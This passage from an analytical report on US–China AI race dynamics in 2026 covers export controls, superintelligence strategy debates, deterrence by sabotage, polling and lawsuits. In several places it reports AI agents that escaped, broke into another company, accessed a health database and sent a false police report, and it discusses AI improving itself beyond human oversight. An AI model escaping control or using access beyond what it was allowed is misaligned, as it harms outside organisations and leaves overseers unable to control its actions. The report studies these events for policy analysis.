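Export controls and news of a rival's progress can still have different effects. News of a rival's progress changes how much effort a company wants to make, while controls reduce how much it can make and give it a reason to find substitutes. DeepSeek's work on reasoning was mostly a response to a rival's progress, but its efficiency owes a lot to the controls. It trained R1's base model on about 2,000 H800 chips, a version that Nvidia had slowed down to comply with the controls, and its engineers had to design around the slower connections between chips. Liang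 said in 2024 that DeepSeek's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips.

US chip export controls influenced what Zhipu automated. The company runs its models on more than 100,000 Chinese-made accelerators. ifeng reports that memory was tight, essential software was missing, and the documentation was so poor that engineers often had to guess how the chips worked. Zhipu set its agents to work on these problems, which a company with plenty of Nvidia chips would have had less reason to do. Some of what looks like a Chinese response to Anthropic is therefore a response to the export controls.

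A new rule will test how much the controls still matter. Chinese companies had been using Nvidia chips in overseas data centres without importing them. Since 19 November 2026, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the United States has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

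That estimate is hard to reconcile with the claim in Global Times' *'Nuclear energy' or 'nuclear weapons'?* (2026) that American restrictions have failed to contain China. Chinese models did come close to the frontier despite the controls, but access to overseas chips may be part of the reason. In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in one comparison, though ABC News reports that it had dropped to ninth by mid-September.

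Export controls also make a joint slowdown harder to arrange. Qing blames repeated unilateral controls for the lack of trust between the major powers, and says this distrust has delayed cooperation on military AI and joint risk assessment. If an American disclosure leads to tighter controls, it may reduce what Chinese developers can do and make Beijing less willing to agree to limits.

### Whether Beijing is racing to superintelligence

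Some China specialists think the Chinese state is racing the United States to build superintelligence. Others think it mainly wants to spread AI through factories, public services and foreign markets, and that it sees superintelligence as an American preoccupation.

Some evidence for racing comes from the Chinese state. Yu Xiaohui, who heads a state research academy, wrote in *Qiushi* in May that faster AI development was a strategic question for the country (Yu (2026), in *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局*). Beijing had shown no sign of wanting to slow down in late July, after the American lab employees' statement on pacing, according to Hajdari (2026), in *As the West mulls slowing AI down will China follow suit*. Companies have gone further. Li (2026), in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI*, reports that Alibaba adopted superintelligence as a goal in 2025, and that Tang calls recursive self-improvement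 a critical path to AGI while warning that it could make human oversight harder.

Sheehan is unimpressed by Alibaba's ambition, telling NBC News, "In reality, they're selling cloud services" (*China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence*, 2025). The political scientist Di Dongsheng urges China to use cheap, open models to win influence in other countries (Di, in *China's AI Strategy*). The AI Plus targets measure how many people use AI rather than how capable it is. jacquesthibs suggests a middle position, in which Chinese companies increasingly believe in AGI but not in a superintelligence far beyond it.

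Both readings could be right, with companies aiming for the frontier while ministries concentrate on adoption. It's also unclear how far Beijing's focus on adoption is a choice. The government may favour practical uses because it lacks the advanced chips for anything else, and it might change its mind if chips became plentiful.

If Beijing is already racing, the full-effort argument applies to it too. Publishing methods would then be the greater danger, because Chinese developers could use them to get more from the chips they have.

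If Beijing is mainly spreading AI through the economy, a figure for how much AI speeds up AI research could be more dangerous, because the state still has money, chips and people it could move to frontier development. Chinese leaders might move them if the figure convinced them that the American lead was about to become permanent. They may well not be convinced, because many Chinese commentators see these figures as salesmanship. A government that expects most of the benefits to come from using AI also has less to fear from being a few months behind.

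Six months after Anthropic's June report, Beijing has announced no crash programme to build self-improving AI. That is mildly reassuring, but the state took 16 months after AlphaGo to publish a national AI plan. The same delay would put a new plan in October 2027, and a secret programme might not be visible even then.

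## How American security writers expect governments to react

Several American security writers have tried to predict what governments will do if AI visibly takes over AI research. Most wrote before any company had published detailed figures. Some expect a government to race if it sees a rival pulling ahead. Others expect it to threaten sabotage, look for a deal, or calm down because it knows its relative position.

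### Aschenbrenner and the race after the wake-up

In *Situational Awareness*, released on 4 June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that AGI could arrive as soon as 2027. According to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, he expected AGI to speed up AI research so much that vastly superhuman AI would follow about a year later. Lawfare reported that he was also raising millions of dollars for an investment fund built on this thesis.

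Aschenbrenner expected visible AI progress to get the attention of both the American and Chinese governments. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he predicted that after a couple more leaps like those of 2023, the US government would realise that AGI was close and take charge of the leading labs. In another chapter, *The Free World Must Prevail*, he expected the same leaps to alert the Chinese government. He thought one sign Chinese leaders would notice was the early automation of software engineering, which is roughly what Anthropic reported in June 2026.

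He expected both governments to race once they recognized the importance of AGI, because he thought even a short lead could be decisive. In the Gulf War, an American-led coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's lost 292 people and killed at least 20,000. He argued that superintelligence could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a country only months behind might never catch up. He thought hopes of a safety treaty were fanciful, because a government that believed in AGI enough to fear it would also believe that falling behind could be permanent, and would expect its rival to cheat.

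Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to keep its methods secret. He thought American algorithms might soon be worth as much as a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times bigger, and that someone could pass on the key ideas in a one-hour call. He also thought the United States could spend six months on safety at a critical moment if it led by two years, but not if it led by only two months.

But Aschenbrenner's plan also requires some openness. Once it was clear that the United States would win, it would offer China a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs. China would accept because it would know it had lost, which it could know only by seeing the American lead. The United States would therefore have to reveal its lead eventually, while keeping its methods secret. This is dangerous because a rival has the strongest reason to attack just before the lead becomes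 impossible to close. Aschenbrenner acknowledges this danger and hopes that the offer would prevent an attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* objects that he seems to assume China would neither start a preventive war nor reject the American terms.

Some of Aschenbrenner's forecast has come true. The US government has taken a larger role, but companies still run their own labs and China has announced no crash programme. Later in 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Aschenbrenner's essay reportedly influenced policy circles in Washington, so he may have helped bring about the reaction he predicted.

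*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report from the consultancy Gladstone AI, says China had announced about $250 billion in infrastructure spending, adjusted for lower Chinese prices. It suggests that this could be seen as the first decisive move in a national superintelligence strategy, and concludes that the race is already on. But China could equally need the data centres to spread ordinary AI through its economy. A spending announcement doesn't show what the money is for, and a writer who already expects a race will probably interpret it as evidence of one.

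### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, also treats self-improving AI as a powerful temptation for states. It says that officials, left to themselves, might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative was to fall behind a rival. But it argues against an American Manhattan Project for AI, and says states can deter each other from such projects.

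They propose a form of deterrence called "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. If one state makes a bid for superintelligence, others sabotage the project covertly. If that fails, they can move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, missile strikes on data centres. A state that expects this response has little reason to start. The authors say they are describing capabilities and incentives that states already have, not advocating attacks.

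States would use espionage to see each other's projects, and the paper also supports inspections and more transparency about data centres. In this account, a state holds back because it knows its rivals are watching and could sabotage its project, whereas a conditional slowdown relies on reassurance instead of threats.

A published research speedup could make this kind of deterrence more effective by showing rivals which project to worry about, but it could also make an attack more likely. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that policymakers will probably dismiss superintelligence as science fiction for now, which makes a preventive war less likely, but that states would be especially willing to risk war if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself very quickly. Regular measurements of automated AI research could convince policymakers that this is happening.

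The main argument for MAIM compares it to nuclear deterrence, and *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out where the comparison fails. A missile can destroy a data centre but not a better algorithm. As algorithms and chips improve, developers may need fewer large sites, so MAIM could delay progress but probably not stop it. If AI also makes projects very hard to hack, missiles would be the only threat left.

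They also worry that if a state hides its work, a rival might wrongly conclude that a data centre holds the dangerous project, fire on it, and risk a nuclear response. Publishing a speedup openly doesn't remove this danger, because it doesn't show where the work is happening or whether there is a second, secret project. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave open whether states should pursue this kind of deterrence, since racing could also end in nuclear war.

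### Kreps and Brundage on speed

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, contains conflicting views on whether faster progress would make the world more stable.

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, thinks the greatest danger comes before AGI, when states don't know what their rivals can do. She draws on Robert Jervis's work on the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others feel less safe. States that can't tell defensive measures from offensive ones assume the worst and respond in kind. AI makes them harder to tell apart because much of the progress is in code and data, which nobody can count like missiles. The longer this uncertainty lasts, the more chances states have to misjudge each other, so Kreps would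 rather get through the period quickly. She also hopes AGI would help governments foresee how a crisis might escalate.

Kreps states that this argument assumes enough transparency for governments and rival companies to follow progress through published evaluations, computing use and other disclosures, even if the designs stay secret. She doesn't show that faster development would produce this transparency. She concedes that a state that opens up while its rival doesn't could be at a disadvantage, and that authoritarian states in particular may prefer secrecy. She proposes addressing this step by step, with measures such as tracking computing power and auditing hardware.

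Her argument supports publishing research speedups much more than it supports increasing them. A government could have the clarity she wants at today's pace or a slower one if developers disclosed enough. Her case for speed also depends on her estimate that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. If AGI is much closer, the uncertain period will be short anyway, and speeding up research would shorten it by less.

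In the next chapter, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argued that speed itself was the problem. He predicted that by the end of 2027, AI would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. He thought competition was already making companies careless. Outside testers typically got a few days to a few weeks with a new model, while two years earlier companies had sometimes delayed releasing models for many months. Brundage accepted that better testing procedures explained some of this shortening.

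He also notes that the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each said that the company might relax its safeguards if others did. A company can use such a clause only if it knows what its rivals are doing. If one company is visibly careless, the others could relax their safeguards too, much as the players in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment tended to copy a competitor's unsafe move. A company that can see its rivals keeping their safeguards can't use the clause to justify relaxing its own.

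The collection's editors think the answer depends partly on whether competitive pressure makes transparency less likely. If it does, Kreps's fast and open race may be impossible, because competing at that speed would end the openness meant to make it safe.

Two other contributors suggest why governments might react differently to the same figures. Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, whether or not they are right. He describes both concealing AGI facilities and being transparent as ways to avert an attack, but a government can't fully do both. James Fearon doubts that AGI would let a state destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons. A leader who agreed with Fearon could see a rival's research double in speed without fearing conquest, while one who agreed with Aschenbrenner might see the same speedup as a threat to national survival.

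### The payoff argument against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing to AGI is against a state's own interests. They start with the payoffs that supporters of racing seem to have in mind, then change them in three steps. The table shows one state's payoff in each situation, and only the ranking of the numbers matters.

| Assumptions | Both hold back | Only this state races | Only the rival races | Both race |
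|---|---|---|---|---|
| The usual case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| A race is more dangerous | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Winning is also worth less | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Cooperation also brings benefits | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The first row is a prisoner's dilemma. If its rival holds back, a state gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If its rival races, it gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Each state therefore races whatever it expects the other to do, and both end up with 2 when they could have had 3 if both had held back.

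The payoff from a mutual race is lower in the second row because such a race would leave less time for safety research and raise the risks of war and of losing control of AI. Even so, each state still does better by racing.

In the third row, the reward for racing alone is lower. A lead in AI may not bring dominance, since rivals can steal models, copy their outputs or sabotage the leader. Even a runaway improvement in AI might not help the leading state, because that state could lose control of its own systems. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy (the best choice whatever the rival does). That is correct in the strict sense, but a state still never does worse by racing than by holding back, and it does better if the rival races.

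A state has a positive reason to hold back only in the last row. There, holding back earns 5 instead of 3 if the rival also holds back, but racing still earns 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only by working together. The case against racing therefore depends heavily on cooperation being worth that much, and the paper doesn't estimate how likely states are to cooperate.

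The table also shows when openness matters. In the first two rows, a state will race no matter what it learns about its rival. In the last row, its best choice is to copy the rival, so it badly needs to know what the rival is doing.

How sure a state must be that its rival will hold back depends on the size of the payoffs, which the argument doesn't specify. If the numbers in the last row were exact, a state should hold back whenever it thought the chance of its rival doing so was more than one in three. If mutual restraint were worth 3.1 instead of 5, the outcomes would rank in the same order, but the state would need to be about 91% sure. A company's blog post might be enough to reassure a state in the first case, but in the second it would probably need inspectors.

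Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a state that races can persuade its rival that racing is necessary, and so create the opponent it feared. A developer that published how much AI was speeding up its research could cause this by accident if a foreign government took the figure as proof of a national effort to win. That government couldn't tell from the figure alone whether the developer would slow down if others did.

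They set aside the possibility that a race could be so dangerous that losing to a rival would be better than racing. In that case, a state would do best to give way to a determined opponent. Each side might therefore try to look determined, perhaps by publicising an impressive speedup, so that the other would give way first.

Aschenbrenner would reject the third row, since he thinks the winner gains complete military dominance. New evidence about research speedups could support either side, because it makes a decisive lead look more achievable but also makes the winner look more likely to lose control of what it builds.

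### Whether racing breeds secrecy

Racing could also affect openness. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that competitors in a race hide their research so that others can't copy it, which also leaves the public with less to debate. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* made the same claim in October 2026, but it adds little independent support because they are two of its three authors and it cites their earlier paper. Neither paper measures whether secrecy increases with competition.

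Frontier developers' behaviour in 2026 only partly fits the claim. Anthropic redacted METR's evidence, but it published more about the pace of its own research as the year went on. Competition may lead companies to protect their methods but not to hide their results, especially when good results attract investors.

If racing causes secrecy, the historical record is harder to interpret, because calm periods would be more open than tense ones even if openness did nothing to keep them calm.

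The October paper also gives a reason to think openness could reduce racing. It casts doubt on the claim that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, citing the AI policy researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that this story came almost entirely from American-linked actors. The paper compares the technology industry's lobbying with past cases in which groups with privileged information and an interest in competition exaggerated foreign threats. Better public information about Chinese AI would make such exaggeration easier to challenge, but it could also confirm the threat if Chinese companies were further ahead than Americans thought.

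Some information could help rivals without making either side more threatening. The paper recommends that states share solutions to alignment, just as the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. No state benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, and sharing would signal that a state wanted to avoid a race. But a method that makes AI easier to control might also make it more useful, so developers may not always be able to share safety advances without also sharing advances in capability.

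### The American reaction to DeepSeek R1

When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Americans saw a Chinese rival nearly match one of their best models. The release showed where DeepSeek stood and much of its method, but not how much AI was speeding up its research. The American response is therefore evidence of how Americans react to a rival's visible advance, and only indirectly of how they would react if a rival disclosed that speedup.

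Much of the reaction to DeepSeek was competitive. According to Goldstein and Salib's Lawfare article *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025), President Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call", and many commentators wanted the government to make sure that the United States won. Sam Altman wrote on X that OpenAI would "pull up some releases", meaning bring them forward. That is unusually direct evidence that seeing a competitor's work led a company to promise to move faster, although releasing a finished model sooner isn't the same as developing one faster.

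Dario Amodei, a leading American executive, argued that DeepSeek's R1 was about as good as the existing trend would predict for a Chinese model. He still cited it as a reason to slow the competitor down by reducing China's access to advanced chips. Better information seems to have made the rival's advance less surprising without making Amodei any less competitive. This is a problem for Kreps's argument, because DeepSeek had been more open about R1 than she assumes developers will be.

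The American race had started before R1, however. The congressional commission had already recommended its Manhattan Project. Trump announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres, the day after R1 came out, so it must have been planned earlier. R1 may have influenced the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which had "Winning the Race" in its title. But by December the government was allowing Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China under some conditions, the opposite of what Amodei had wanted. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites this decision as evidence that Washington hasn't consistently behaved as if it were racing.

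Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib saw R1 as a reason to race less. They compare AI development to a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish, while the opponent has all ten miles to go, might sensibly run. If both runners are at the starting line, each has a good chance of dying, and they would do better to agree to cancel the race.

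This seems to contradict the models in which close rivals take the greatest risks, but those models don't let the players make agreements. Goldstein and Salib accept that if the race can't be cancelled, a runner should "run like mad". So learning that a rival is close can make a deal more attractive, but also intensify racing until one is reached.

Their second argument is that a small lead is worth little and each further gain is worth more. For example, an AI that is 5% better might bring a country an extra 5% of world output, while one that is 10% better might bring 20%. Near a tie, extra effort would therefore gain a country little, and its rival could match it. But if AI speeds up AI research, a small lead now could grow into a large one later, so it would be worth more than its immediate benefits. A published speedup weakens this argument unless the rival can show that it is speeding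 up just as much.

Goldstein and Salib propose that the United States and China share control of, and profits from, a joint frontier AI lab. They recognise that each side would worry that the other was racing in secret, but they hope each could check, because the most powerful models would need large, conspicuous facilities and only the very best models would matter. But DeepSeek's efficiency showed that a developer can sometimes do more with fewer chips than outsiders expect. A government watching data centres from outside also couldn't easily tell how much of a lab's research was done by AI.

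The reaction to R1 came closest to what Aschenbrenner predicted. Americans who saw a rival advance mostly called for more effort or tighter controls, and the two governments didn't set up a joint lab. But the chip sales in December show that even a government that talks about winning may put other interests first. The case for cooperation is about what governments should do, so their failure to cooperate doesn't show that it was wrong.

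## Whether visible progress produces public pressure for caution

Voters and campaigners can push a government towards caution even when its security advisers want to race. For a disclosure to slow AI down this way, people have to notice the progress, worry about it and organise. Then officials have to act and developers have to change course. Officials may also act on a disclosure before most voters have heard of it. AI progress was unusually visible in 2023 and again in 2026, so those two years are the best test of whether visible progress creates public pressure for caution.

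### Public opinion after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. People learned about AI progress by using these products or seeing them in the news, not from figures on the pace of AI research.

The longest run of comparable surveys comes from Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026). Pew asks American adults whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited.

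| Survey dates | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 12–18 December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 31 July–6 August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 12–18 August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 9–15 June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 22–28 June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Only the 2021 survey came before ChatGPT, and its question differed slightly, describing AI as computer programs that learn tasks humans typically do. The December 2022 survey took place two weeks after ChatGPT's launch, when most people had not yet tried it. Concern then rose 14 points in less than eight months, mostly because fewer people had mixed feelings. Over the same period, the share of adults who told Pew they had heard a lot about AI rose from 26% to 33%.

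People clearly noticed AI and worried about it in 2023, but the surveys can't separate the effect of GPT-4 from the effect of the public warnings that followed it. Also, because the survey question is about AI in daily life, someone worried about chatbots in schools would give the same answer as someone worried about extinction.

Since then, concern has stayed between 50% and 52%, although AI has improved enormously. ChatGPT may have changed people's minds by making AI familiar, which can happen only once. If so, publishing evidence of a research speedup is less likely to change them again, because it describes more progress in something people already know about.

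### The letters, the executive order and the summit of 2023

On 22 March 2023, eight days after GPT-4 came out, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

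On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The statement placed no specific demands on them, which probably made it easier to sign than the March letter.

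Officials acted within the year. President Biden's executive order of 30 October required companies to tell the government when they trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, and to share the results of their safety tests. The threshold was about five times Epoch AI's estimate of the calculations used to train GPT-4, and the order did not limit training above it. That same week, the European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, met at Bletchley Park in England and signed a declaration that the most advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm.

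Despite the public pressure, no leading developer announced the pause that the March letter had requested. Altman said in April that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time, but he didn't present this as a response to the letter. In May, Google announced that it was training Gemini, which it launched in December and described as better than GPT-4 on most benchmarks. Elon Musk signed the letter about two weeks after registering a new AI company, xAI, which released its first chatbot in November.

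Investors weren't deterred either. According to Stanford University's AI Index, private investment in generative AI reached $25.2 billion in 2023, almost eight times the total for 2022. Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic four months after Anthropic's chief executive signed the extinction statement.

Several of the official measures were also fragile. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. The next month, the United States and Britain both declined to sign the declaration at a follow-up summit in Paris.

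The AI Safety Institute that Britain launched at the 2023 Bletchley summit, since renamed the AI Security Institute, still tests frontier models. One of the incidents behind Anthropic's summer pause in 2026 happened during a British government test. The concern of 2023 may therefore have helped to slow a developer three years later, by leading the government to fund people who could find a problem.

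### What Americans thought of the pace in 2026

Anthropic's June report gave the public its first detailed figures on how much AI was contributing to AI research. If such figures alarm people, the number who think AI is moving too fast should have risen after the report came out.

Large majorities already thought AI was advancing too quickly before Anthropic's report. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) reported in *Americans and AI 2026* that 63% of American adults said so in February, while 2% said it was advancing too slowly. YouGov (2026) found 71% on a similar question in early May, and about two-thirds in a poll that ended three days before the Anthropic report.

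The figure was 64% in late September, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). By then, OpenAI had also revealed that its agents had escaped and broken into another company. The pollsters offered slightly different answer choices, so comparing their results could miss a shift of a few points but is unlikely to miss a large one.

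The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes closer to a proper test because its two rounds of interviews covered mostly the same people, 1,241 of whom took part in both. The first round ended on 20 March. The second ran from 16 June, 12 days after Anthropic's report, to 19 July, two days before OpenAI disclosed the break-in.

Respondents' views of AI barely changed between the two survey rounds. The share of adults who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI went from 65.4% to 67.9%, and the share who expected AI to be bad for the country went from 41.9% to 39.5%. Neither change was statistically significant. The share who had heard at least a moderate amount about AI was 78% in the first round and 76% in the second, so the report doesn't seem to have reached much of the general public. It went viral among the small part of the population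 that follows AI.

The only large change was in opposition to new data centres nearby, which rose from 49% to 61%. It grew among both Republicans (from 39% to 54%) and Democrats (from 57% to 69%). Annenberg didn't ask people for their reasons, so some may object to electricity bills or noise and have no opinion about self-improving AI.

Other surveys suggest that views had already become more negative before the summer. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported a March Quinnipiac poll in which 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported a share of 53% after the summer's speedup figures and agent escapes.

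Worry about jobs has grown more clearly. In Pew's surveys, the share of adults who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in August 2024 to 71% in June 2026. Ortutay and Sanders report that in September about eight in ten Americans thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Politicians could respond to the concern about jobs with retraining schemes and leave AI research alone.

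Polls find wide support for slowing AI development. In a September Quinnipiac poll that offered four options, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a survey of 1,000 registered voters in which 58% opposed companies building AI smarter than humans at nearly everything. None of these questions mentions AI doing AI research, so the answers don't show how people would react to learning how much AI speeds up that research.

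The surveys count against one version of the claim that openness fuels racing, in which a frightened public demands that its country win. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, eight in ten voters preferred careful AI development to rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. In the September survey by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, slightly under half of adults thought it highly important for the government to focus on competing with China. Republicans cared more about this than Democrats.

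So far, though, neither party has had much to gain from the issue. About four in ten Americans in the same survey trusted neither party on AI, and only about half of those who identify with a party thought their own was better at handling it.

### What prompted the lawsuits and inquiries

People who work on AI policy reacted more than the public did. Axios traces the calls for government action in 2026 to three disclosures: Anthropic's April announcement of Mythos, its June figures, and OpenAI's account of the July break-in. Only the June figures were about AI speeding up AI research. Altman said the break-in was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and within days he told reporters about the need to pace development. More than 1,000 AI company employees also signed their letter in July.

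Four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco on 12 November. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). They also want the judge to bar AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research into more capable systems (EconoTimes, *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems*, 2026).

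The case relies on a California law against unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the nonprofits call unlawful, including recursive self-improvement, building AGI, and releasing systems that hack other people's computers. The nonprofits also have to show that the companies have harmed them, and they say they had to divert money and staff from other work to deal with the threat.

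Fear of self-improving AI is an important part of the lawsuit, but incidents come first in the complaint. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with OpenAI's escaped agents, then describes other cases in which AI agents accessed an Australian health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. The complaint's next paragraph describes the companies' own warnings that AI may soon improve itself without human help. The headline of Public Citizen's press release, *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026), mentions bioweapons and cyberattacks but not self-improvement.

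The complaint's introduction relies much more on frightening remarks by company leaders than on measurements. It quotes Altman saying in 2015 that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", and cites Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Both remarks predate the 2026 speedup figures, so the nonprofits could have made much of this case without those figures, but arguing that the danger was close would have been harder.

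The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, has focused on incidents. Its investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies became public at the end of September. In mid-October, according to Bot Mutiny, the commission demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic. The European Union's AI Office has also asked both companies for information about agents that hacked outside organisations.

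Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in June, is mostly about harm to ChatGPT's users. The Florida Department of Legal Affairs accuses the company of helping mass shooters, encouraging suicides and addicting children. It blames these harms on OpenAI's "insatiable quest to win the AI arms race", so it treats racing as a motive for carelessness with a product people already use.

The response most closely connected with self-improvement came on 18 November, when the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its commitment to pause unilaterally if necessary. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, including Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute wrote the 2023 pause letter, and the psychologist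 Steven Pinker. Some signatories want AI development to go faster, so not everyone signed out of fear of a speedup.

Anthropic's openness seems to have contributed to this criticism. In its June report, the company described both how far it had automated its research and why that might be dangerous, so critics could easily see the contradiction. They would have had less to quote from a company that automated its research without disclosing it.

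### Whether the warnings are marketing

Several of these campaigns rely on what AI companies say about their own technology, and critics doubt the companies mean it. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, as saying of Anthropic's June proposal, "I don't think it's a genuine call to slow down". He thinks the increase in AI-written code shows that AI is helpful, not that it has made a great leap. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, accused the big companies of jumping on a "hype train". The Fudan researchers saw the June figures as advertising to investors before Anthropic's share sale.

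Other critics suspect companies of seeking favourable rules. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to win regulation that would suit it. Expensive safety requirements could protect a large company from smaller rivals that can't afford them.

The lobbying record doesn't fit well with the second suspicion, that AI companies want heavy regulation to keep out rivals. According to Axios, New York state legislator Alex Bores pointed out that OpenAI had tried to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. Anthropic did support a California transparency law in 2025, but the law's strictest requirements apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million, so it burdens Anthropic more than a newcomer.

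Bores made a different criticism, which is harder to answer. He argued that technology companies have long said one thing in public and paid lobbyists to push for the opposite. If so, they risk little by warning about AI, because they can still block the rules that the warnings might inspire.

One reply is that the people giving the warnings believe them. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, wrote that he and his colleagues "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance above 10% within a decade and wrote that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, which a company would be unlikely to advertise. But sincere people can be wrong, and a company can still use their warnings in its marketing.

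The nonprofits give another reply in their complaint. They distrust the companies at least as much as Giansiracusa does, but they write that the companies "are not wrong" about the danger and that scientists and independent experts agree. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about AI's risks, and Bengio has never run an AI company that competes with OpenAI. On research speedups, METR's outside estimate matters more than any executive's opinion.

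The complaint also cites Anthropic's share registration document of 10 November, which warns that a catastrophic AI incident could do more damage than the whole insurance industry could cover. A company faces legal penalties for misleading investors in such a document, so the warning deserves more weight than one in a blog post. But companies also have a reason to list even remote risks there, because doing so helps protect them from later lawsuits.

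Distrust of AI companies doesn't seem to stop Americans from worrying about AI. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Gallup (2026) found that only 27% trusted businesses to use AI responsibly. Because trust is so low, a speedup figure checked by an outside group will probably persuade more people than one a company publishes about itself.

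Using the companies' warnings against them in court could also make them less open. The complaint quotes a remark from 2015. If executives conclude that any frank statement may end up as evidence, they could publish fewer warnings and vaguer figures, and the public would learn less about how fast AI research was going.

### Effects on the speed of development

By early December 2026, public pressure had changed what AI companies must explain and answer for much more than it had changed how fast they develop AI. Swenson writes that the Trump administration had mostly encouraged the companies to police themselves, and Congress had not regulated the technology. Democrats won back control of Congress in November after stressing the need for regulation, so this may change in 2027.

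The consumer protection inquiries concern how companies behave. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices, and Anthropic has said that the investigation could be costly and force it to change how it designs its models. Such changes might take up staff time, but a company could make them and still automate its research as quickly as before.

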